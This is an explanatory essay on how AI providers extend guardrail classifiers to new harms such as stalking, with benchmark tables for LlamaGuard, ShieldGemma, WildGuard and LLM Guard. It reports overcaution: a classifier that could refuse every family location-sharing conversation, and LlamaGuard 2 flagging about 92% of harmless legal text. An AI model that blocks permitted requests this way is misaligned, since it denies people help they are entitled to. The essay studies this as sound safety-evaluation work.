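A rate of 0.05%, or 2,000 of the provider's 4 million conversations, could also hide a serious problem for a small group. If 400 of the 4 million were about families setting up location sharing, a classifier could refuse all of them and stay well within that rate.

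The successor covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These harms are unusually easy to define. The published constitution takes its list of the most dangerous chemicals directly from an international treaty, and there is no equivalent treaty for the questions a stalker might ask.

### Adding a category to an existing guardrail

A provider may prefer to extend its existing guardrail. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (May 2026), Mo, Wen and colleagues combined nine datasets into a benchmark of 32,460 conversations with 15 categories of harm. They tested existing guardrails before and after fine-tuning them on labelled examples. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the individual categories.

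| Guardrail | Accuracy, safe or unsafe | Macro F1, naming the category |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3-8B, as released | 70.0% | 3.9% |
| ShieldGemma-9B, as released | 63.7% | 40.8% |
| LlamaGuard3-8B, fine-tuned | 88.2% | 68.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B, fine-tuned | 88.6% | 69.7% |

LlamaGuard detected many of the harms as unsafe, but it scored 3.9% because it could not sort them into categories that differed from its own. ShieldGemma, whose designers intended users to supply their own policies, did far better at this sorting before fine-tuning. The second column matters to a provider that wants to send stalking cases to a specialist team, but not to one that only wants to block them.

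Fine-tuning closed most of the gap, but it required labels for every category. The improvement also carried over poorly to new data sources. The fine-tuned LlamaGuard's macro F1 was only 28.9% on two datasets left out of training.

Training a guardrail on new harms one after another can weaken its earlier learning. When Mo and colleagues fine-tuned a single model on five areas of harm in sequence, it got worse at naming categories. Their alternative, RouteGuard, trains a small classifier for each new area and leaves the old ones unchanged. A router selects which classifiers to run on a conversation, and only the router needs retraining, on a fifth of the data from all areas. This protects the older categories, but each new classifier still needs labelled examples, which the provider could generate from a definition, as Sharma and colleagues did.

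### Where definitions go wrong

A short definition can easily cause a guardrail to misclassify people. Suppose the provider defines stalking as tracking a person's location without their consent. A father with advanced dementia may be unable to consent, so a guardrail that applied the definition as written would flag a daughter who tracks him to keep him safe. If the provider adds an exception for carers, a stalker can avoid being flagged by claiming to be a carer.

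The provider could instead prohibit tracking "in order to control or harm" someone. That describes the harm better, but most stalkers don't state their purpose, so the guardrail would have to infer it from details such as a recent break-up or a request to hide the tracking app. Two careful reviewers might disagree about such a conversation.

Synthetic examples can hide this problem. A language model asked to write stalking conversations will probably produce many in which the user's motive is obvious, and a classifier may do very well on them while missing real stalkers who are more discreet. The provider should test any definition on real conversations, including harmless ones that nearly meet it, before using it to block anyone.

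### A general instruction to flag serious harm

All these methods need someone to think of the harm first. A provider could try to avoid this by adding an instruction such as "flag anything seriously harmful, even if no category covers it". A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what stalking does to people, so it might recognise a stalker's request even if the provider had never considered stalking.

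Sumers and colleagues' monitor had an instruction of this kind and caught the unlisted attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, but few harms are that easy to recognise.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives indirect evidence of how far guardrails' existing concepts of harm extend. Its benchmark, apparently the same one as *GuardSet-X*, draws its harms from more than 150 official policies and pairs harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topics. The table gives recall followed by the false positive rate, in percent. The false positive rates are calculated from the published F1 and recall, assuming that half of the examples are harmless.

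| Guardrail | Finance | Law | Data protection (GDPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, using GPT-4o | 76 / under 1 | 56 / 1 | 74 / 25 |
| WildGuard | 77 / 1 | 64 / 3 | 90 / 81 |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 83 / 74 | 87 / 92 | 60 / 27 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 0 / – | 0 / – | 0 / – |

Of the 19 guardrails tested, LlamaGuard 2 had the highest recall on law, but it also flagged about 92% of the harmless legal examples, so it was evidently flagging text for being about law. WildGuard could separate harmful from harmless examples in finance and law but hardly at all in data protection. LLM Guard's results are more encouraging, since it caught most of the financial harms with almost no false alarms. However, some of the guardrails had probably been trained on similar harms. Kang and colleagues also generated every harmful example from a written rule, so the benchmark contains only harms that someone had already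 thought of.

Harms that are new to society as well as to the provider are likely to be the hardest to detect. For example, emotional reliance on a chatbot produces friendly conversations that contain no dangerous request. ChatGPT's default model scored low on OpenAI's emotional reliance tests despite extensive safety training, which suggests that what a model learns about harm in general doesn't automatically extend to a harm that people have only recently begun to describe.

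A provider could run a fairly simple test of how much defining a harm improves detection. It would run one guardrail twice over the same stalking and family conversations, first with only the general instruction and then with a definition of stalking, setting the thresholds so that both runs flag the same share of family conversations. If recall on stalking were 30% with the general instruction and 80% with the definition, the general instruction would be too weak to rely on for blocking, but the guardrail could still use it to flag the first cases for a reviewer, who could then write the definition.
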